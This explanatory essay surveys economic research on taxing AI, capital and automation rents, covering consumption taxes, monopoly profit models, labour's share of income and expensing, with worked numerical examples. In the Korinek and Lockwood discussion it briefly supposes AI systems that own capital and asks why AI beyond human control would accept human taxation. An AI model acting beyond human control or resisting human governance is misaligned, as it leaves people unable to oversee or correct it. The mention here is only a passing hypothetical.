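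They would make up most of the difference with consumption taxes, because these don't discourage saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or $108 next year. If a tax takes a fifth of all spending, these amounts fall to $80 and $86.40, so waiting still brings 8% more. A 25% tax on the $8 return would cut the gain from waiting to 6%. A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth when its owners spend it.

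Evasion and untaxed work at home limit how high a consumption tax can go. Once it reaches that limit, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return, because that tax takes more from people who own more capital. The best rate is higher still if the government can't tell rent from the normal return and has to tax both equally. If a tax on the normal return wastes 20 cents of output for each dollar it collects, a tax on rent wastes nothing, and 60% of profit is rent, the combined tax wastes only 8 cents per dollar. The government can then set a higher rate before the harm outweighs the benefit, especially if a few people own most of the rent. This argument matters less under expensing, which already separates much of the normal return from rent.

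If AI did nearly all the work, people who own no capital would live on government payments. A tax on the normal return could no longer lower their wages, but it would slow the growth of the capital that funds those payments.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more speculative economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of its output, so there is little human consumption to tax. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so if capital earns 8% a year, the tax takes about half of the return.

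In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) thinks governments could expand consumption taxes fairly easily, since most rich countries already have them. He worries more about displaced workers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives equal payments, but he doubts that a universal basic income would help societies adjust and suggests subsidising work instead. He also points out that most countries tax capital income despite theoretical arguments against it. He thinks taxing owners of capital helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit could outweigh the lost investment. He also asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow humans to tax them.

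### Three models of AI taxes

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. In the simplest version, half the workers are engineers, who can build AI or produce other goods. AI can replace the other half. Before AI, each group earns $50 of every $100 of output. The table shows incomes when an engineer building AI can match the output of four replaceable workers. For monopoly, it also shows incomes when she can match nine.

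| | Competing AI suppliers, four workers | Monopoly, four workers | Monopoly, nine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $125.0 | $118.6 | $149.2 |
| Replaceable workers' pay | $25.0 | $34.6 | $26.9 |
| Engineers' pay | $100.0 | $72.2 | $92.9 |
| Monopoly profit | – | $11.8 | $29.4 |

Workers whom AI can replace earn exactly what it would cost to have AI do their work. Anything that makes AI more expensive, such as a monopoly or a tax on AI use, therefore raises their pay, but it also lowers output and engineers' pay.

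In Jackson and Kanik's model, any profits tax below 100% leaves the monopolist's choices unchanged, so its owners bear the whole tax. But at first the tax raises too little to compensate replaceable workers. When an engineer can match four workers, the workers have lost $15.4 and the monopolist's entire profit is $11.8. Profit doesn't cover the loss until an engineer can match about 5.9 workers. Even at nine, a 28% tax would raise only $8.2, compared with a loss of $23.1. Until profit is large enough, Jackson and Kanik would also tax engineers, who gain more than the workers lose. Under competition, the tax rate needed to compensate workers peaks at 25% in this example, then falls as output grows. The model's monopolist doesn't have to recover the cost of earlier research, so its profit is pure rent, unlike much of a real developer's profit.

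*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) adds savings and differences in wealth. In its model, households can't insure against losing their skills and receive only part of the rent from automation. The paper compares long-run outcomes with and without automation under two sets of assumptions.

| Change caused by automation | Adverse case | Productivity-led case |
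|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |

In the adverse case, AI makes existing equipment obsolete and leaves more people in low-skilled work. If AI instead helped people move into higher-skilled work, consumption at the same level of automation would be nearly twice as high. A tax that stopped automation would double consumption in the adverse case and cut it by 15% in the productivity-led case. Even in the productivity-led case, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation.

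Bayraktar places the United States close to the boundary between the two cases, slightly on the adverse side. This result depends on how much exposed workers lose, which Bayraktar assumes rather than estimates, and small changes to that assumption reverse it. Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on concentrated AI rents that would apply only when conditions look adverse. The government would return the revenue to exposed, low-wealth workers through tax credits.

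The surcharge in the model also differs from a tax on rent because it rises with how much a firm automates, which slows automation. A real surcharge on profits above a benchmark would leave the most profitable level of automation unchanged, and the firm's owners would bear it. The payments to workers would still help them, but the slowdown in automation that raises consumption in the adverse case wouldn't happen.

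Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, ask when a government should tax AI to help redistribute income. Their model has cognitive workers, such as analysts, and manual workers. The government can't tell who could do which kind of work, so it must limit its aid to each group to keep members of the other from earning less to qualify.

As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, AI narrows the gap by competing with cognitive workers. This makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that cognitive workers consider taking manual jobs, it widens the gap, and the government should instead tax AI and subsidise ordinary machinery. Paying everyone a basic income doesn't change either result. The model has no rents, so its results apply mainly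 to taxes that reach AI's normal return, such as slower deductions for chips, and much less to a profits tax with expensing.

### Will labour's share fall?

According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), workers' share of income depends on whether production still needs people. If it needs both people and AI, AI becomes plentiful and cheap while human work stays scarce, so workers keep a stable share. If AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%. Taxing or sharing capital income would then be the only effective way to spread the gains.

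The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubts that labour's share of income will fall far. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* reports that the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, and argues that displaced workers usually find new occupations. By its calculation, the share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year to reduce federal revenue, and to about 21% within ten years to keep revenue below its starting level. This test is lenient because it checks only whether revenue falls in dollars, while pensions and public salaries also grow with the economy. However, it leaves out the extra tax that owners would pay on their larger profits.

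Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, puts labour's share near its long-run average of 69%, while Bayraktar cites an official figure of 54.1% for early 2026. The figures differ mostly because Michel's excludes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays $57 in wages and loses $17 to depreciation. Wages are 57% of output but 69% of what remains after depreciation. If depreciation rises to $20 and wages fall to $55, wages drop to 55% of output but stay at 69% on Michel's measure. AI chips wear out quickly, so the official share could fall without owners becoming richer.

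Michel also cites a review in which 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. The two-input formula gives 0.3%, so the review's estimate seems about ten times too high. Michel's point that machines have generally raised pay doesn't depend on that estimate, but AI may affect workers differently from earlier tools.

### Tax breaks for machines and jobs

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the American tax system pushes firms to automate too much. According to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, they estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is about 25%, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15% in the 1990s to about 5%. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of an earlier draft, identifies the immediate write-off of equipment as the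 main thing to change.

Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned about tasks where a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, because automating these adds little to output but still displaces someone. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that the best mix of taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. They would add a tax on automation only if Congress couldn't adopt that mix.

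Michel objects that expensing merely gives machines the same treatment as wages. That is right about the profits tax. The main remaining difference between hiring a person and buying a machine is payroll tax, so whether taxes favor automation depends partly on who bears it. If workers bear it through lower take-home pay, as most economists think, it doesn't raise the employer's cost of hiring. If pay can't fall, for example because of a minimum wage, the tax makes machines more attractive.

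The evidence on factories suggests that tax breaks for machines have created jobs. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used confidential Census data to compare American factories that received larger and smaller tax breaks on investment. Those with larger breaks invested more and employed more people, especially production workers, who work directly with the machines. Wages and productivity didn't rise. The Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment* cites a study with a similar result for local employment between 2002 and 2011.

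These studies compare factories or places, so some of the extra jobs may have come from elsewhere. Their findings are also more compatible with those of Acemoglu and colleagues than they seem, because a tax break for all equipment subsidizes forklifts as well as robots that replace people. The equipment can create jobs on average even if firms eliminate jobs with the last few tasks they automate. An AI system that processes insurance claims is more like a robot that replaces people than most factory equipment was. But ending expensing would also make forklifts more expensive.

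### Rent sharing at firms with few employees

Under expensing, a higher profits tax can still reduce pay at firms that share their rents with employees. The share of the tax this shifts to workers depends on how many there are. Suppose the example firm, with $120m of rent, employs 5,000 people at $100,000 each. Raising the rate from 21% to 28% adds $8.4m a year to its tax bill, or 8.9% of the rent its owners kept after tax. If the firm responds by cutting everyone's pay by 0.5%, workers lose $2.5m a year, or 30% of the extra tax.

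If AI does most of the work and the firm earns the same rent with only 200 employees, the same 0.5% pay cut would cost them $0.1m in total, about 1% of the extra tax. For employees to bear 30% again, each would have to lose $12,500 a year. Staff paid largely in shares might lose that much, but otherwise the owners would bear nearly all of the tax.
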